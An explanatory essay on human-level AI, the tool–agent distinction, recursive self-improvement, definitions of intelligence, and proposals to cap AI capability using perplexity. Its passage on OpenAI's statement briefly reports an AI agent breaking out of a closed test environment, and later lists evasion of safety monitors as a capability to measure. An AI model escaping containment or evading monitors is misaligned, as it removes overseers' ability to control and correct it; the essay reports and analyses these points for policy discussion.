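# Human-level AI, machines that build better machines, and the difference between tools and agents

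## What do human-level AI, tool, agent and singularity mean?

A human-level AI is an artificial intelligence system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. Researchers have discussed such a system since the field began in the 1950s, and many of the largest AI companies now hope to build one within a decade. People can also judge a machine by what it helps to produce. Machinists use lathes to cut the parts of more precise lathes, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. The British mathematician I. J. Good extended this idea in 1965, when he argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The singularity is the expectation that machine intelligence will soon far exceed the human level in this way.

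A tool extends what its user can do, while the user chooses the goals and the actions. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction prominent in debates about AI safety in 2012.

We can ask of any machine whether it is as able as a person in every area, whether it can help make something more capable than itself, and whether it acts on its own. Capability here means what a system can get done on stated tasks, whatever goes on inside it. A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others, as four machines show.

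### Four machines

An ordinary forklift can lift more than any person but does almost nothing else. Workers may use it to carry steel through a factory that builds a bigger forklift, so it helps in a small way to make a machine that can lift more than it can, though it adds nothing to the design. It moves when the driver works the controls.

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. Stockfish, a free engine, is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, according to the release notes for version 18. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, the usual rating of chess strength. Engines also help to make stronger engines. The developers of Stockfish 16 used data from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from its own play, with each generation training on what the previous one had produced, until it was superhuman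 at chess, shogi and Go. Whether a chess engine acts on its own depends on how people connect it. The same program that picks and plays its moves in a tournament only recommends moves on a commentator's laptop.

Chip-design software arranges circuits on a chip, and an engineer sets the targets and accepts or rejects the layout. Better chips then run the next version of the software faster, so the software contributes to a more capable successor without acting by itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, counts AI-assisted hardware design among the weak improvement loops that are arguably already running.

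The last machine is an AI model that does research. A language model begins as a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, developers feed the network immense amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce errors in the network's predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reinforce outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or a working program. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The trained model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser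 and control of a computer. The software runs the model in a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model of 2026, describes it filling in online forms, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents of this kind an AI research task, which was to train bad habits, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. People chose the habits and the tests. In most of the experiments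 the agents worked on much weaker models, but in one, Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general index of capability, produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours the stronger model reached 65% on an audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that its developer, Anthropic, released after full training. The weaker model therefore helped to make a stronger one, but it did so by improving the behaviour of a model that was already more capable.

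How far such a system acts on its own depends partly on which part of the work one looks at. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a starting idea by an experienced researcher did no better than agents left to choose their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create new tests for AI, found that people were still pivotal, most of all in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible because searching for the best method under a fixed score is a narrower job than deciding what is worth scoring.

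| Machine | As able as a person across the board? | Can it help make something more capable than itself? | Does it act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | No | Barely: it can carry the parts | No |
| Chess engine | No | Yes: stronger chess engines | In a game, yes; as an aid to analysis, no |
| Chip-design software | No | Yes: chips that run its successor faster | No |
| AI research model of 2026 | Not yet, though superhuman at many tasks | Yes, in part | Yes, within a task that people set |

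Chip-design software and the research model both help produce better successors, but only the research model acts on its own. The forklift and the chip-design software both need an operator, though they differ greatly in what they contribute to the next machine. None of the four has a plain yes in the breadth column, so that column needs an imaginary example. Suppose a system matched the median office worker at every mental task but did nothing except answer when asked. It would be human-level but not an agent. Its breadth also wouldn't establish that it could help build a better AI model, since the median office worker could not.

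### Intelligence and skill

The table describes capability and leaves out intelligence, which is harder to define. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' well-known definitions had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, including a program that acts at random or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever sends the observations, together with a reward, which is a number for how well things are going.

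In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads, winning the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess, unlike a player who follows a fixed rule. On this account, intelligence is the ability to do well across a great many such games, most of them unfamiliar.

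To turn this into a measure, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, capped at 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but every environment still counts. The formula is useful as a definition of intelligence, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program.

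The measure sharply separates intelligence from skill at one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a V close to the maximum for chess but a low one nearly everywhere else. Chess is complex enough to carry little weight in the sum, so Deep Blue's total score is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

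Neither this definition nor any other is universally accepted. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 others. It also quotes a rival definition from the AI researcher Pei Wang, who describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt while short of knowledge and resources. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Roger Schank's remark that intelligence "means getting better over time". A program that plays perfect chess and never changes has no intelligence by Schank's wording, but a little by Legg and Hutter's. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even people who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by measuring capabilities, one set of test tasks at a time.

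### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and he and Marcus Hutter are co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their measure as a background scale. Because the scale is continuous, the paper marks approximate regions on it instead of exact thresholds. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level AI, a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify. They point out that the first human-level system will therefore be far above human level at many things from the start. The term "human-level" describes such a system's breadth and its weakest areas better than its overall ability.

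The standard for superintelligence, or ASI in the report, is much higher. A system must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, does not count because it is superhuman in only one domain. A system as good as a single expert in each field would not count either, and would fall between the two terms.

Any standard based on human performance depends on the tools people have, because better tools let them do more. At the extreme, humans could reach superintelligent performance at anything by building a superintelligence and asking it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the humans in their comparison to the technology of 2010. Their benchmark is a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with that technology. A superintelligence would reliably beat that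 group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each improvement to AI increases the ability to make the next one. Ord uses the term very inclusively. It applies whether people do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether a system edits its own files or helps to build an entirely new one. It also applies whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some modest multiple, or fizzle out. The singularity thesis is the prediction that such a process will carry machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time.

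"Singularity" also has an older meaning in mathematics, and the two are easy to confuse. Let A be the capability of AI, however measured. If A grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that dA/dt = kA, the growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. The computing power behind AI has grown roughly this way. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold rise each year. An exponential curve gets very steep, but its value is still finite at any given date.

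If the speed depends on a higher power of A, so that dA/dt = kA^r with r greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the growth is hyperbolic. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers, and their work makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years. After three and a half years speed has risen eightfold, while an exponential with the same first doubling would have reached about 3.4. At four years the exponential reaches 4, but the hyperbola has no finite value, which makes that point a singularity in the mathematical sense.

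Of these two kinds of growth, only the hyperbolic one has such a point. Some other growth that is faster than exponential doesn't have one either. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), which produces a doubly exponential curve that overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. In general, if dA/dt = f(A), the time A needs to pass every finite level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. A singularity occurs when that integral is finite and growth never stalls on the way. Some curves that meet these conditions are not hyperbolas, so Ord prefers the wider term "singular growth".

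Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in the infinity itself. Growth of every kind runs into limits and bends into an S-shape, so the practical question is how high the curve gets before it bends. The singularity thesis can therefore be true of a process that has no mathematical singularity. Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the word famous, thought the doubly exponential curve was more plausible, because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

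## Is human-level intelligence a sensible target for engineers?

People are the main evidence that human-level AI is possible. A human brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb and can learn both to cook and to prove theorems, which shows that a physical system can do these things. Nobody has comparable evidence that a mind could outperform every expert in every field. Researchers can also compare a machine with people. If it is unclear whether a program has understood a contract, they can compare its reading with a lawyer's. Employers already pay for human abilities, so a machine that had them would find buyers.

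### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the American AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers can measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would necessarily make it possible to automate most of the tasks people perform for pay.

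Testing machines on jobs has practical advantages over testing them in conversation. A program can get through a short chat by being evasive, but evasion won't help it balance a payroll. Measuring the share of jobs machines can do also gives credit for partial progress, although the result depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. If machines can do 900 of 1,000 occupations, and the other 100 employ half of all workers, the machines score 90% by occupation and 50% by worker. Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them, so the list of jobs would need constant revision.

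Nilsson advised against raising the score by writing a separate program for every occupation. He preferred a single general-purpose system with a core of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, which people could then teach to do any of thousands of jobs. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) quotes Alan Turing's observation that one universal machine can do the work of all the others, so nobody needs "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs". Turing's machine still needs a new program for each job, but a teachable system would save much of that labour because people who know the job could train it themselves. Today's language models are closer to this plan than to a collection of special programs, since developers pre-train one network and users then direct it to very different kinds of work.

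### Birds and aircraft

A well-known objection to making human-level intelligence the target comes from the history of flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, write that the search for artificial flight succeeded when engineers stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the goal as a machine that flies so much like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but can't land on a branch. Engineers who insisted on matching birds at everything would have spent a great deal of effort on that ability, which airliners don't need.

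The comparison counts against the Turing test, which rewards machines for resembling humans. It counts less against Nilsson's test, because an employer wants correct accounts and does not mind if a machine prepares them differently from a person. But Nilsson's test uses a list of human jobs, so it leaves out anything useful that no human can do.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a different lesson from flight in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He imagined a time machine taking researchers from the 1890s into the cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours. They go home certain that artificial flight is possible and start copying what they saw, including the seats and the double-paned windows. Brooks was criticising colleagues who tried to reproduce the visible products of human thought without the underlying mechanisms. He thought human-level intelligence was too complex and too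 poorly understood to divide into the right parts, and recommended building complete but simple robots first.

Brooks's story gives a reason to doubt that the bird analogy offers much guidance. Aeronautical engineers knew they needed lift and could measure it in a wind tunnel. AI researchers don't agree on the equivalent quantity, so they can't easily follow the advice to stop copying nature and study the principles. The flight in the 747 also showed that artificial flight was possible but revealed little about how to achieve it, and the existence of people is similarly limited as evidence about human-level intelligence.

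The Wright brothers steered their aeroplane by twisting its wings, an idea that came partly from watching birds in flight. Language models are also developed partly by imitation. Pre-training teaches them to imitate human text, while post-training can reward a correct result whether or not a person would have reached it the same way.

### One level or many?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He gives the example of a squirrel, which can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, something no person could do. He rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence with mice near the bottom, people higher up and future machines above them.

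Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, adds that humans are not fully general. He reserves the term AGI for something much stronger than human-level AI, an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn. By that definition, people are not general if a machine can learn even one task that they can't. Yampolskiy lists several such tasks, including estimating someone's facial appearance from a recording of their voice and working out a password from the sound of typing.

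He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The same information would still reach the brain, yet LeCun is sure that the patient would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit doesn't rely on that arrangement, so it would learn equally well from the scrambled signal.

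Yampolskiy opens with a company presenting a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 because most people can't do it in their heads. No engineer would take the arithmetic out of a computer to make it more human. So human level can serve at most as a minimum for each ability. Yampolskiy's stronger conclusions are less convincing. He defines AGI so that it equals superintelligence, then writes that the debate about how fast AI will move from one to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But how long engineers would need to get from a human-level system to his universal one doesn't depend on how he defines AGI.

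Kelly's argument also has a gap, because distinct abilities can still rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is broadly true of AI models. This is why the research group Epoch can usefully merge many benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. But a scale that ranks models sensibly against each other may still be a poor way to compare them with people, whose strengths are different.

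Results from 2026 show how large that mismatch is. In early December OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shape of four-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Yet in August *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested research judgement and found that the best model agreed with experts about which of two safety proposals was better 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Even within software work the level is hard to measure. Early in the year the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The upper end of the estimate was 60 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where the model failed.

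With a profile like this, the date of human-level AI depends on how we combine the abilities. If a system must match people at everything, the date depends on its weakest ability. If an average is enough, the date depends on how much weight we give mathematics compared with, say, judging research or cleaning a hotel room. The effects need not begin on either date. A system can put translators out of work even if it can't clean anything, and Yampolskiy observes that an AI need only surpass people in a few strategic areas to be dangerous. Engineers would therefore do better to set a target level for each ability they care about than to set one for the whole system.

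### What the target encourages

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries about what happens if engineers succeed in building human-level AI. He distinguishes machines that imitate people, and so can replace them, from machines that help people do things they could not do before. As machines replace more workers, he argues, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. If people remain indispensable, they can demand a share of the gains.

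Brynjolfsson illustrates the economic cost with Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth. Suppose Daedalus had built machines that could do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but no vaccines or telephones, because nobody's job was to make them. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new goods and services. Nilsson's test also leaves out such inventions, since its score rises when a machine takes over a potter's job but not when somebody invents the microscope.

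The objection is partly about how machines are used, not only how they are designed. A firm can use the same programming model to dismiss half its programmers or to attempt projects it could never have afforded. But the aim still matters, because researchers build systems that score well on their tests. Brynjolfsson adds that the American tax system favours replacing workers by taxing income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

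Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, want the field to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that researchers use the term for different things and so appear to agree when they do not. They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, since nobody can say what evidence would count as reaching it. They describe a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins because of funding or luck instead of merit, and a "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because it is supposed to do everything. They recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of them, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the communities that AI affects.

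Nilsson's test deals reasonably well with the objection that human-level AI is a vague goal, since one can check whether a machine does a given job. But someone still has to decide what counts as doing a nurse's job safely, and the criteria for an accountant will be different. General systems have still been more productive than a strict preference for specific goals would suggest. Researchers spent decades on separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions before single language models overtook most of them. That is a reason to build general systems, but not a particular reason to aim for the human level.

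### Does anything special happen at the human level?

The target would matter more if reaching it set off rapid further growth in machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted in 2002 that machines would roughly match people only briefly before becoming far more capable. Walsh (2016), an Australian AI researcher, objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that human intelligence covers a range on a wide spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. He says people who predict runaway growth beyond it rarely explain whether they mean the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans were less special than they had believed, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about human intelligence. He accepts that a tipping point may exist but sees no reason to expect one at the human level.

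His question about which humans are meant is a good one. The appeal to Copernicus is weaker, because the human level could matter for a practical reason unrelated to our place in nature. People currently do much of the work of AI research, especially deciding what to try. Once machines can do all of it, a company can add researchers by running more copies of a program instead of hiring. The relevant level is a professional AI researcher's skill at AI research, which is far above the median person's. Skill in most other areas is irrelevant. The threshold probably won't be sharp, since machines already do parts of the job.

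Bostrom's brief period of equality between machines and people has also been hard to find so far. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but almost thirty years later models were still worse than people at judging research proposals. Machines may overtake people quickly at any single skill, but doing so across all skills has already taken decades.

Defenders of a human tipping point often reply that people are the only creatures that build artefacts to amplify their own minds, and the only ones intelligent enough to design a new intelligence. Walsh answers that this "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could start a singularity. People might fail to design a superhuman machine, or they might design one that is unable to set off runaway growth.

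Walsh is right if the reply is meant to prove that a singularity would follow. We know that people build computers, but we can't infer from this how much each new generation of machines will add. In one of his examples, a system starts at level 1, improves by 0.5, and then gains half as much in each generation as in the one before. It reaches 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and keeps improving forever without reaching 2. Such a system could pass the human level without anything dramatic following, because its gains stay below the feedback threshold, the point at which one improvement leads to further improvements at least as large.

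Walsh's charge does not refute a more modest reply: if people can do AI research, then a machine with all the relevant abilities of a human researcher can do it too. This follows from the description of the machine and doesn't assume a singularity. As for whether people could build such a machine, Walsh himself predicted in the same article that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away. He disagrees with believers in the singularity mainly about what happens after that.

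### The human level as a reference for limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This gives the human level a new use, as the baseline for a limit. Constantin (2026) summarises the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

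OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says made it lose ground to competitors. But Constantin notes that the statement includes no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the statement, Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That describes the current text fairly, though a limit could still follow if laboratories agreed on a measure.

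The measure that OpenAI proposes is perplexity. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often quote the loss itself, also called log-perplexity.

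Good prediction can require a good deal of understanding. Working out what a computer program is supposed to do, for example, helps in predicting its next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that these figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same portion of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training.

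Perplexity is a poor measure for limiting how far AI may exceed people, because it doesn't place people at a useful point on the scale. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports that human volunteers were consistently worse at predicting text than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines overtook people years ago, when they were still far behind at most jobs. Laboratories could use perplexity to limit how far each model goes beyond the last one, but they would need other evidence to relate that limit to human ability.

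Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later, in post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan relies on. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

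| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's view, loss tends to show the least a model can do, whereas a safety limit should be based on the most it can do.

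He also thinks the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if laboratories could not improve pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Comparing companies is also difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores vary with the data and with how a model divides text into tokens.

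Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap based on perplexity. It examines reasoning models whose developers publish the trained network. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. If the same held at the leading laboratories, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and companies under a cap would have a stronger reason to look for gains that don't depend on perplexity. Halving the pace could still allow useful time for safety work, so the estimate is a stronger argument against making perplexity the only limit than against using it at all.

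Kaplan would still track loss but add three other measures, which Faisal lists as capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories, because the public often cannot use the most capable models. Of the measures, the effect on research is the most relevant to whether AI can help make something more capable than itself. A model could greatly speed up research while remaining worse than people at many other things, so a limit that applied only once AI matched people in every area would take effect too late.

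## Can a maker produce something more capable than itself?

An AI model can help build a more capable successor only if a maker can produce something better than itself. An old principle in philosophy seems to rule this out. In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes wrote that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and he used this to argue that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinitely perfect being, reasoned that an imperfect creature like himself could not have produced it, and concluded that a perfect being must have put it there. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he compared this to asking how somebody got the idea for a very intricate machine. The person might have seen such a machine, studied mechanics thoroughly, or been clever enough to invent it.

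Descartes's scale of "reality" has very few steps, and it doesn't measure capability. A colour or a shape has less reality than the object it belongs to, and any finite object has less than God. A crude lathe and a precise one are both finite objects, so his principle allows the crude one to cause the precise one. The claim that skill can't exceed its source goes further than his principle, and it has many everyday exceptions, such as a chess champion whose parents and teachers all play worse. A defender of the claim could answer that nobody designed the champion. For machines, the claim would then have to be that a designer can't give a machine an ability the designer lacks.

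Ada Lovelace suggested in 1843 that a machine's abilities are limited by what people know how to tell it to do. She wrote in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact instantly sees all its consequences. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing how to answer every opening.

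Surprise is not very strong evidence, since a faulty calculator can also surprise its owner. Turing had a better answer later in the same paper, where he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and teaching it with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Lovelace's sentence would still be true of such a machine, because people would know how to order it to learn. But what it could do afterwards would depend on both its instructions and its lessons, which could contain things its designer never knew.

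### Darwin's inversion

Turing's learning machine has a designer who understands something about learning, but Charles Darwin's theory of evolution needs no designer. In 1868 one of Darwin's critics, R. B. MacKenzie, complained that, according to the theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how ...". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" that put Absolute Ignorance in the place of Absolute Wisdom. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), agrees that the inversion is strange but thinks Darwin was right. Offspring vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the descendants inherit what helped, none of which requires anyone to know what the result will be.

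Dennett gives the example of the caddis fly larva, which builds a sieve to catch food in running water. The sieve resembles a lobster trap, and both have their shape for similar reasons. People who make lobster traps can explain most of those reasons, but the larva can't, and neither its brain nor natural selection contains any record of them.

MacKenzie would have been right if variation were the whole theory, because ignorance alone can't produce a design. But the theory also includes selection by the larva's surroundings. Larvae whose sieves let the food through leave fewer descendants, so over many generations the surviving designs come to fit the currents and the prey. This fit built up through a very long series of failures and did not exist in any earlier designer.

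Dennett finds a second inversion in Turing's work. Before electronic computers, scientists employed hundreds of people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, to do their calculations. These people knew what arithmetic was, but Turing showed that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is. For Dennett, the two inversions together explain how understanding could arise from parts that understand nothing.

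Sceptics of evolution have often pointed to some organ or ability that they say a blind process could never produce. Dennett answers that evolution has repeatedly produced innovations he calls cranes, which make later evolution more efficient. Sex and language are two examples. A third arose when one cell took in another and kept it alive instead of digesting it, gaining abilities that had taken more than a billion years to evolve separately. Cranes show that a process can improve its own means of improvement, though the timescale is discouraging for an engineer. They don't settle whether such a process counts as intelligent.

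### A chess machine that outplays its designer

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1952, in a talk and an article called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, he considered how an engineer might deliberately produce the effect Darwin described. He wanted a machine that could form better judgements about a position than its designer could supply, rather than one that won simply by calculating more moves ahead.

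Suppose a mediocre player designs a machine to play a game. The designer gives it the rules, a way to tell whether it has won, and a source of random variation. The machine uses the variation to try different ways of judging a position, including some the designer would never have thought of. It plays games with each one, keeping those that win in memory and dropping those that lose. The machine needs the variation to go beyond what the designer put in, and the memory to build on earlier games.

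Such a machine can learn at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, from a game that ends in a win or a loss. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20 is 1,048,576), so in the best case twenty such games could identify the best of a million strategies. A real machine would need far more games, because luck affects results and most games repeat information the machine already has.

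Choosing the test does not earn the designer all the credit, because the test is only whether the machine has won, which any beginner can recognise. What makes a move good is a fact about chess, and the machine learns about it from the games. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers, gives his answer that the true designer of the machine is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

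A critic could also rightly say that randomness is not a source of skill. A machine that tried the same strategies in alphabetical order would learn just as much from the results. Randomness only saves the designer from thinking of the strategies in advance. The choice of opponents matters more. A machine that played only its designer might learn to exploit that person's weaknesses and still lose to a stranger, so it needs varied opponents, or copies of itself that improve as it does.

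In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the program a list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much weight each deserved or even whether it was good or bad. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that trained on its own games, later did without such a list.

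### Selection in two stages

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the argument from games to problems of every kind. He wrote that getting an answer is essentially selecting it from all the possibilities. Producing possibilities is easy. A child who doodles symbols might write down a true equation from trigonometry. If the equation has 13 symbols and each could be any of 50, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so about 73 binary digits can specify it. Ashby calculated that if we read a gas molecule's turns to the left and right as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation over 100,000 times a second. Producing a true equation therefore doesn't require mathematical ability. The child becomes "not more but less productive" on becoming a mathematician, because he or she learns to reject the false equations.

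Ashby then took up the familiar objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared it to a medieval engineer who might have argued that no machine can amplify a person's power, because no machine of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a person puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker's muscles lift the coal into the furnace, and then the burning coal makes the steam that drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the coal can hold far more energy than it takes to lift it.

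He thought selection could work in the same way. A gardener who chooses a sieve doesn't pick out the stones one by one, but chooses the thing that will. The directors of a firm who appoint a personnel manager are choosing the person who will choose the staff. To measure the gain, Ashby used the number of yes-or-no decisions that a selection requires:

selection in bits = log2(number of possibilities)

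Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one from two, which is 1 bit. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 entries, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log2 50,000). The 1-bit choice has led to a 15.6-bit choice, although both people selected the same plumber.

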